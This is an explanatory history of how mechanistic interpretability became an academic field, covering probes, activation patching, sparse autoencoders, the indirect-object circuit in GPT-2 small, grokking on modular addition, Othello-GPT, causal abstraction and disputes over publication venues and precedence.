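# How mechanistic interpretability became an academic field

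## What mechanistic interpretability is and how computer science publishes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining and altering the computations inside it. Training adjusts a network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs are good, but no programmer decides what those numbers do together, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to trying to turn compiled machine code back into source code that a person could read.

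Chris Olah, then at the AI company OpenAI, coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that he wanted to set his work apart from saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels with the most influence on a classifier's output. They count four meanings the name has since acquired, some technical and some social. This section uses the simplest, which is explaining a model's behaviour through its internal computation. The research developed in companies and on internet forums, and universities took it up from about 2022. The rest of this section describes what the researchers do and how computer scientists get credit for it, to help explain why the move to universities might have mattered.

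### Inside a language model

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", as a human reader would. Researchers still study its internals because it is small and anyone can download it. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), sentences with this pattern make good test material because the right answer is a single word, which makes scoring easy, and because researchers can vary the names, places and objects without changing the grammar. The model also got about one in five wrong in that paper's run, which gives researchers failures to compare with the successes.

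GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then revise these lists one after another. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the sentence. For instance, a head might read from the position of "Mary" and write something about that name into the list at the final "to". The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "to" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its prediction for the next word. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, which determine how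 the heads and MLPs behave, are fixed after training.

Each layer adds to the running lists without replacing them. If $x$ stands for the lists entering an attention layer with heads $h_1$ to $h_{12}$, the layer outputs $x + h_1(x) + \dots + h_{12}(x)$. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Because the heads' contributions are added, a researcher can remove or replace one without changing the other eleven in that layer.

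Working out what the activations represent is harder. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic unit of a neural network is the feature, which they identified with a direction in the activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. In InceptionV1, the image classifier they studied, a family of neurons responds to curves, each neuron to a different angle. Other neurons respond to more than one kind of thing, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that they make connections harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

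Their explanation was superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, though the features then interfere with each other slightly. This works best for features that rarely occur together. InceptionV1, for example, builds a clean car detector in one layer and, in the next, spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as one.

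The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular tool for trying to separate features that overlap in this way. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_m$, with *m* often in the tens of thousands, and approximates each activation $x$ as a sum $f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$ in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. It is trained to reproduce $x$ accurately while using few directions at a time. An SAE applied to the list at "to" in the Mary sentence might yield a direction that becomes active whenever a name has occurred twice, but the model itself may not compute with that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the output of an SAE as candidates that the researcher has to test by changing them and watching what the model does.

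### A probe, a patch and a circuit

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. For the Mary sentence, a researcher would write a few thousand sentences on the same pattern, with the first-named person giving the apple in half of them and the second-named person giving it in the rest. The researcher would record the activations at "to" after, say, the eighth layer, and train the probe to predict from them alone which person gave the apple. If the probe succeeds on sentences that were not in its training data, the information is available at that point in the model. This does not show that the model uses the information, because the probe sits outside the network and does not affect its output. Even the conclusion that the information is available depends on proper controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without them, some early probes seemed to extract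 more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes a sentence with a different right answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is now "John". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activations of a single component, such as one attention head, with those from the clean run. The researcher then measures the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one, so a head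 that moves it back towards positive when patched must carry information about who did the giving. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, few enough to test every one. The results depend on which corrupted sentence the researcher chooses. Swapping the giver tests for information about the giver, while replacing both names with new ones would also pick up heads that only carry the names.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour. Researchers combine findings like these to explain how a circuit produces the answer. For the Mary sentence, some heads might detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared. Other heads would pass that information to the position of "to", where it steers a last group of heads away from "John", and this group copies the remaining name to the output. *Interpretability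 in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported a circuit of roughly this shape in GPT-2 small. Its parts were attention heads, whereas Olah and colleagues had built circuits out of features, and the term is still used for both. To check a proposed circuit, a researcher can disable everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called faithfulness.

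The three tools support claims of different strength. A good probe shows that the model holds some information, and a good patch shows that a given component affects the answer. A circuit is a claim about a whole mechanism, so it takes far more work to establish and has far more parts that critics can dispute.

### How computer scientists publish

Computer scientists usually publish their main results as conference papers, while researchers in most other sciences give conference talks first and then publish in journals. Three large annual conferences dominate machine learning: NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs a separate group of conferences for research on language. Authors submit a complete paper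 by a fixed deadline, several other researchers review it over the following months, and the conference rejects most submissions.

Review at these conferences is generally double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not learn who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. This is meant to keep a famous name or employer from deciding the outcome. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server, usually arXiv, before review or without ever seeking it. Posting one establishes who had a result first and lets others build on it at once, but it can undermine anonymous review because it carries the authors' names. For years the ACL conferences protected anonymity by restricting preprints around the submission deadline. Saphra and Wiegreffe count that policy, since dropped, among the reasons mechanistic researchers stayed away from those conferences.

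Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually lasting a day. Many are non-archival, meaning they review and present papers but do not publish them, so authors can still submit the same work to a conference. For example, the non-archival ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability in July 2024 took submissions of four or eight pages, reviewed them double-blind, and gave authors an answer in under four weeks. The organisers welcomed papers under review elsewhere and excluded only work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. Workshops like this let researchers present unfinished ideas, get criticism, and meet others working on the same subject.

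A shared task is a competition in which organisers release data and a scoring rule, teams submit their systems by a deadline, and everyone can see whose method did best. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is new and sound on its own terms, and authors largely choose their own comparisons, which they cannot do in a shared task.

People outside the subfield can recognise and count an accepted conference paper. For a PhD student, it goes towards the thesis, and a hiring committee that has never heard of sparse autoencoders will still know what NeurIPS is. Untenured professors need publications to get tenure and to win the grants that pay for students. A forum post, by contrast, appears the same day, can report a half-finished or failed experiment, and draws comments from the people who care most about the question. Some of those readers work for companies and charities that hire and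 fund in the area, so a good post can also make a career, though perhaps not a university one.

Posts are also hard to count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of formal publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The 2024 ICML workshop alone accepted 93. Part of the gap exists because some researchers do similar work under other names, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also point out that much of the field's output appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases do not list. An administrator who relied on the database would therefore have seen little of the field's work.

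The volunteer editors of Distill (2021), an online machine learning journal that specialised in interactive articles, had hoped that publishing such work in a journal would give it the same academic standing as ordinary papers. After four years they gave up on the idea. They had come to think that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not change their position. Few people had tried harder to make the plan work, but their view of institutions was an impression, and they offered no figures on hiring or promotion.

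### Essays outside peer review, 2020 to 2021

The circuits research also started in *Distill*. *Zoom In*, which six OpenAI researchers published there on 10 March 2020, opened a series of illustrated essays on InceptionV1. Distill peer-reviewed its ordinary articles but not this series, which it presented as a "thread" of invited short articles containing early-stage exploratory research. It let contributors to earlier articles choose new ones, with an uninvolved editor to settle disagreements. The participants organised the work in an open Slack channel.

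Olah and colleagues acknowledged that researchers did not agree on how to judge such work. Those from deep learning wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and those who studied human-computer interaction wanted trials with users. Olah and colleagues argued for a third standard, borrowed from natural science, in which a researcher makes a falsifiable claim about a small part of one network. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. For the curve detectors, they gave seven lines of evidence, including handwritten weights that largely reproduced the original detectors' behaviour. They admitted that they had only anecdotes to support their broader conjecture that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They also reported that some colleagues worried the research was too qualitative to count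 as science, and replied that the discovery of cells under the microscope had been qualitative too.

*Distill* stopped taking submissions in July 2021. By then several of the circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and turned from images to language. On the home page of their Transformer Circuits Thread, they explained that they would previously have submitted to *Distill* but were now making a website instead. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* appeared there in December 2021. It had been informally reviewed, and the authors thank several researchers at other institutions for detailed comments. They later added a summary of follow-up work and a correction to the same page. A bug in their software had spoiled one diagram, and the model had more interaction between its heads than they had reported. Formal review probably would not have caught the mistake,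 because conference reviewers seldom rerun an author's code. However, the website did not provide a judgement from anyone the authors had not chosen. Anthropic has continued to publish informally, and in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Institutionalization here means that research of this kind gains university posts, venues that review it, funding, infrastructure that outsiders can use, common tests, and teaching. At the end of 2021, the circuits researchers had company salaries and a website. Academics who had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016 had more institutional support, with their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018 and a track at ACL's main conference from 2020. Few of the circuits researchers submitted papers to either.

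## First peer-reviewed papers and the quarrel over precedence, 2020 to 2023

In April 2020, a month after *Zoom In* appeared, academics in natural language processing (NLP) posted two papers in which they altered the activations inside language models to see how the output changed. Their field had produced the BlackboxNLP workshop and the ACL track, and they did not use Olah's new name for this kind of work. The circuits researchers and the people who gathered around them on forums turned to language models later and began presenting their own papers at conferences in 2023. Several NLP researchers then told them that much of what they presented had been done before.

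### Interventions in academic papers

Both 2020 papers tried to show whether a model uses the information it holds, which probes cannot show. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. To measure one neuron's share of that change, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had taken in the "man" sentence. This procedure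 is essentially activation patching, though the paper did not use that term. They found that much of the effect ran through a small part of the network.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Anyone who dances also moves, but "not" reverses the inference, so anyone who is not moving is not dancing. A short algorithm solves such problems perfectly. It works out how the two words are related, stores the result, and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from Google, on examples with negation. They then altered its internal states to see whether its answers changed as they would if BERT stored and used the relation between the words in this way. The answers did change this way on large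 subsets of the examples, hence the "partially" in the title.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied Vig and colleagues' analysis to factual knowledge. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the name, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came through the MLPs, and little through attention.

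Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and they tested the idea by editing one. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in the MLP as a table that returns a value for each key. The key $k_*$ is the activation pattern that stands for the Space Needle, and $v_*$ is a value chosen to make the model answer "Paris". ROME replaces $W$ with

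$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. The formula guarantees that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while disturbing the rest of the table as little as possible. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. A successful edit shows that a middle layer can hold a fact. It is weaker evidence about where the fact was before, since Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers would do.

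### Research on forums, and whether to publish it

Many members of the newer group came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that these newcomers often joined because arguments about existential risk had made them fear that language models could endanger humanity, and they hoped that understanding the models would help. Until mid-2023 the group shared most of its results on Discord and Slack, at invitation-only meetings such as one at MIT, and on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss such risks. In *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), for example, the interpretability team at the company Conjecture wrote up its conversations with researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and thanked several contributors who preferred to stay anonymous. Many NLP researchers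 did not know that this community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that its members took the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

Some in the group doubted that they should publish at all, because understanding a network better may also help people build stronger ones. According to a comment under *Interpretability externalities case study*, people on Twitter worried that interpretability research had contributed to H3, a new design for language models. Their worry helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely, although Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post as a case against publication.

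The commenters disagreed more sharply. One argued that openness was bound to help interpretability researchers more than people making AI stronger, because there were so few of the first and so many of the second. Another replied that current methods were harmless only because they did not yet work well, which also meant that they did little for safety. A third objected to seeking academic prestige because the people who confer it would reward whatever helped them build better models. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne took nearly the opposite view and wanted to recruit academics aggressively, arguing that they would publish something anyway and would come for the intrinsic interest or the status. The same commenter also expected them to drift towards work that improves AI as well, and to dilute the forum's influence over what people publish. *If interpretability research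 goes well, it may get dangerous*, another forum post, praises the research but gives reasons for keeping some of it closed.

Nobody in the debate had much evidence. Even the commenter who described the H3 case added that it should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. The worry did not keep the group away from conferences either. Chan co-wrote one of two papers that ICLR published in the spring of 2023. In slides for a later talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe mark that conference as the first to publish self-described mechanistic work.

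### A circuit of 26 heads

The other ICLR paper came mainly from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. On 100,000 such sentences, the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name by 3.56 on average, and the right name came out ahead 99.3% of the time. (The accuracy of about 80% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* is lower, presumably because there the right name also had to beat every other word.)

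Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so a head can look important when it only influences another head that affects the output directly. They introduced path patching, which replaces the output only along a chosen path. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no right answer.

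They first looked for heads that act directly on the output. The three that stood out attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. They then looked for heads that determine where the name movers attend and found four that steer them away from "John". Those four relied on earlier heads, which detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Two other heads lowered the score of the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, they were surprised that the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the job, and the researchers added eight of these backups to the circuit.

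The result was 26 heads in seven classes, or 18% of the model's 144 heads. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at every position in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. Let $F(M)$ be the average score difference for the full model and $F(C)$ the difference for the circuit alone, with every head outside it fixed at its average activation on the three-name sentences.

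- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness** guards against missing a spare part. If a model had two identical circuits side by side, either one alone would pass the first test. The circuit and the model should therefore stay alike when the same heads $K$ are missing from both, which means that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers sampled. Random sets and whole classes gave small differences, but a search that assembled the worst set head by head reached 3.09.
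- **Minimality** requires every head to matter. Each one changed the score by at least 1% of the original 3.56, once suitable other heads were gone.

A difference of 3.09 is nearly as large as the whole effect the circuit is supposed to explain, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails the hardest tests. They also compared it with a smaller circuit that lacked the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct answer's score. The smaller circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on that measure the extra heads made the explanation worse. The larger circuit did better in tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the head-by-head search found failures of similar size in both. The analysis also left out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task with only the first MLP, and the researchers skipped some checks on individual heads for lack of time.

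The circuit suggested a way to make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. If the model rules out "John" because the name occurs twice, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

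Formal criteria and a baseline gave reviewers something to check that most forum posts lacked. The preprint of November 2022 already contained all three tests before ICLR had announced its decisions, which suggests that they did not come from peer review. The authors may still have had reviewers in mind. The circuit has since become standard knowledge. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 lists the circuit's main kinds of heads, though its answer names Anthropic as the discoverer.

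### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a much smaller network and explained it more completely. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and showed it 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to get nearly all of the rest right, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

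Nanda worked out from the weights that the network was doing trigonometry. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

then let it add the numbers by rotating around the circle. For each possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. On a single circle some wrong answers would score almost as well, so the network adds up the results for five values of $k$. These reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the output, performance got much worse. When they removed everything except the five, the network's error fell by 70%.

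This also let them watch the algorithm form. They measured how well the partly trained network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The trigonometric solution had started to develop after about 1,400 passes, long before the test scores rose. The scores jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while the network was losing its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues admit that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their measures apply only to this kind of task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

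The paper grew out of a private investigation, according to its statement of contributions. Nanda, an independent researcher, did most of the reverse engineering, and he thanks Olah and his team at Anthropic for their mentorship. He and Tom Lieberum had posted an earlier version online in 2022. Chan, at Berkeley, did much of the framing and technical writing. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Berkeley, suggested presenting the results as "progress measures", an idea from recent theoretical work on learning. Steinhardt is also an author of the indirect object paper, so the newer group had academic help with its first conference papers.

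Theorists soon took up the problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later proof that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the discovery that other training settings produce different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) calls modular addition a canonical problem.

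### Who did it first

In 2023 NLP researchers made their complaints public, mostly on social media, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected them. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of the mediation and ROME papers, wrote that one new paper ignored about five years of relevant research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

The complaint is strongest for activation patching. In his popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper, but that paper cites Vig and colleagues for the underlying analysis, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to the two 2020 papers. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, which depends on it. The complaint is much weaker for the indirect object paper, because Wang and colleagues state that path patching generalises Vig and colleagues'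 method.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into what models do. This answer has some merit, because Vig and colleagues measured which components mattered, whereas Wang and colleagues tried to explain what job each kind of head performs and how the jobs fit together. But Geiger and colleagues had also sought a whole algorithm. They wrote it down first and then looked for it in the network, while Wang and colleagues started from the network. The academics therefore have the better claim to the tool, while the newer group can claim the most detailed explanation of a natural behaviour yet attempted in a language model. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that circuit analysis was new in computer vision, where it began, but it lost much of its novelty when the researchers moved to language.

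Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral historians, since both were on the programme committee of the BlackboxNLP workshop on 7 December 2023, which tried to bring the two sides together. The proceedings, BlackboxNLP's *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2023), list mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics and a paper by Nanda and two co-authors among its talks. The organisers also invited mechanistic researchers to an hour-long panel at the end of the day, where the divide came up. Nanda conceded that his community had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the specialised NLP venues. Difficulty getting papers accepted can hardly have been the reason, since the workshop accepted 46 of its 66 submissions. A year later, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic researchers still rarely came, despite invitations.

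By this time the word "mechanistic" could mean four things, which Saphra and Wiegreffe separate as follows:

| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network leading from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals, with or without a causal test |
| Narrow cultural | Research by members of the newer community |
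| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

Vig and colleagues' paper is mechanistic in the first sense but not the third, while the reverse is true of a probe trained by a LessWrong regular with no intervention to back it up. Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires an explanation to trace the complete path from input to output, but this would exclude much of the newer group's best-known early work.

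Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the label's broadest meaning to what academics stood to gain by adopting it. Students were looking for advisers, funders were looking for people to fund, and charities concerned with AI risk had already given millions to mechanistic research. The newer community was also energetic and accounted for much of the growth in interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, had noticed that the subject excited prospective PhD students more than any other. The explanation is plausible, and both authors were well placed to observe what happened. But they present it half in jest ("There is free pizza") and do not count how many academics adopted the term or ask them why.

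## University groups and the methods they brought, 2020 to 2026

Most of the professors who led university research on mechanistic interpretability came from other fields, such as computer vision, data visualisation, linguistics, physics or statistics, and kept many of the tools and questions of those fields. At Harvard, a lab known for visualisation looked for a representation of a game board inside a small model. At Stanford, linguists and philosophers worked out what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

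### From images to language

David Bau spent about twenty years as a software engineer at Microsoft, BEA and Google before he started a PhD in computer vision at MIT in 2015. The neural network papers on his CV begin in 2017 with work on what single neurons in image models respond to. He then edited the rules inside an image generator (2020) and an image classifier (2021). The ROME paper (2022) described a similar way to edit facts in a language model. Its first author, Kevin Meng, was one of Bau's undergraduate researchers. Bau has been an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston since 2022. He still publishes on image generators, and he directs NDIF, a shared service for experiments on large models.

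Between MIT and Northeastern, Bau was a postdoc at Harvard under Martin Wattenberg, who runs a lab there with Fernanda Viégas. The pair became known for their data visualisation work at IBM and then Google, and their lab often studies what an ordinary user could see or change. In *Inside the Black Box*, Weaver (2025) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard they built on Meta's Llama model. It displays the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender and income, and the user can correct an estimate with a slider and watch the answers change. In a study with 19 students, seven said explicitly that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent. That finding reflects users' impressions rather than the dashboard's accuracy, and participants at a 2025 workshop worried that some probes of this kind reflect stereotypes.

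Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together, added a link to neuroscience. Its *Annual Report* (2026) lists model interpretability as one of its research programmes. Thomas Fel, a fellow there for almost two years, told Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, that interpretability researchers and neuroscientists had been using the same method, dictionary learning. This method looks for a set of simple patterns that combine to reproduce many different signals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one version of it, and signal processing has hundreds of others, so Fel could compare the assumptions behind them. FAR.AI's page *Thomas Fel* reports that SAEs are highly unstable, and that requiring each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real data makes them much more stable.

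### A model that learned Othello

The Harvard lab produced Othello-GPT with Bau and a co-author from MIT. The work addressed a dispute about whether language models learn only which words tend to follow others, or also represent the situation a text describes. Jacob Andreas's language group at MIT had found in 2021 that two language models at least weakly encoded the state of a simple described world. A board game allows a stricter test, because a short program can compute the exact position after any sequence of moves.

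In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which flips them to the player's colour. The researchers wrote each game as a list of moves such as "E3", using 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can move, and never showed the model the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it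 had never seen.

To look for the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every tile as black, white or empty from the activations after each move. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer. A probe with a hidden layer of its own got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Such a probe is powerful enough that it might have computed the board itself, so they also tried it on an untrained network. It got about 26% wrong there, so most of its success depended on something the model had learned.

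Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel had recommended in a review of probing that researchers check their probes with interventions. Li and colleagues did so. They would pick a tile, say a white disc at E6, and adjust the activations $x$ until the probe read the disc as black:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board that the probe reads, $B'$ is the altered board, $L$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Later layers can restore the old board from unchanged activations, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves that it predicted and legal moves that it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another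 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have seen these boards in training, so this result is the best evidence that it works out moves from an internal board.

The paper also includes maps that reflect the lab's background in visualisation, colouring each tile by how much changing it affects a predicted move. For the model trained on random games, the maps highlighted the tiles that made the move legal. The maps for a version trained on championship games were more complicated, as would be expected if that model had learned some strategy.

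Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that it was linear. It relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. A linear probe then got 99.6% of tiles right, compared with 75% when the labels were colours. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict colour. A tile is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move, and no weighted sum can express that either-or rule.

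With the right labels, a much simpler intervention worked: adding one direction to the activations flipped a disc. It averaged 0.10 errors per case, about as good as the earlier method. A linear representation is also easier to trace to its source, because the residual stream is a sum of each component's output. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found attention heads that attended only to "my" moves and others that attended only to "yours". However, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may have a shortcut for positions with few empty tiles.

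The main finding has held up in other models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. All of these models had trained on Othello games. Li and colleagues left open whether models trained on ordinary text represent the world in similar detail.

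### Causal abstraction at Stanford

Atticus Geiger, then a linguistics PhD student at Stanford, developed causal abstraction with the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard. This theory defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) credits Icard with the point that a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, can represent any program. A researcher can therefore change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two still agree.

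To make the matching change, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result of every swap. The network processes one input, called the base, with activations swapped in from another input, called the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this algorithm-first strategy "what-then-where".

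Early versions assumed that each variable in the algorithm had its own group of neurons, and they searched through possible groups by brute force. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dropped both the assumption and the brute-force search. They explain why with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The algorithm stores p and q in separate variables and outputs "true" if both are true. The network takes $x_1$ and $x_2$, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden neurons:

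$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) produces a sum above that, 1.88, so the network is always correct.

Suppose $h_1$ stores p, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, copying p from the source makes both variables true, so the answer changes to "true". In the network, $h_1$ goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is too low to change the answer from "false", so on this test the network does not carry out the algorithm.

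The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so all the hidden layer does is rotate the inputs. Rotating it back gives two new coordinates:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = x_1 \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = x_2$$

Copying $y_1$ from the source now changes (0, 1) into (1, 1). In the original neurons, that is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network answers "true" as the algorithm predicts. The other swaps work too. The network did store p, but spread it over both neurons.

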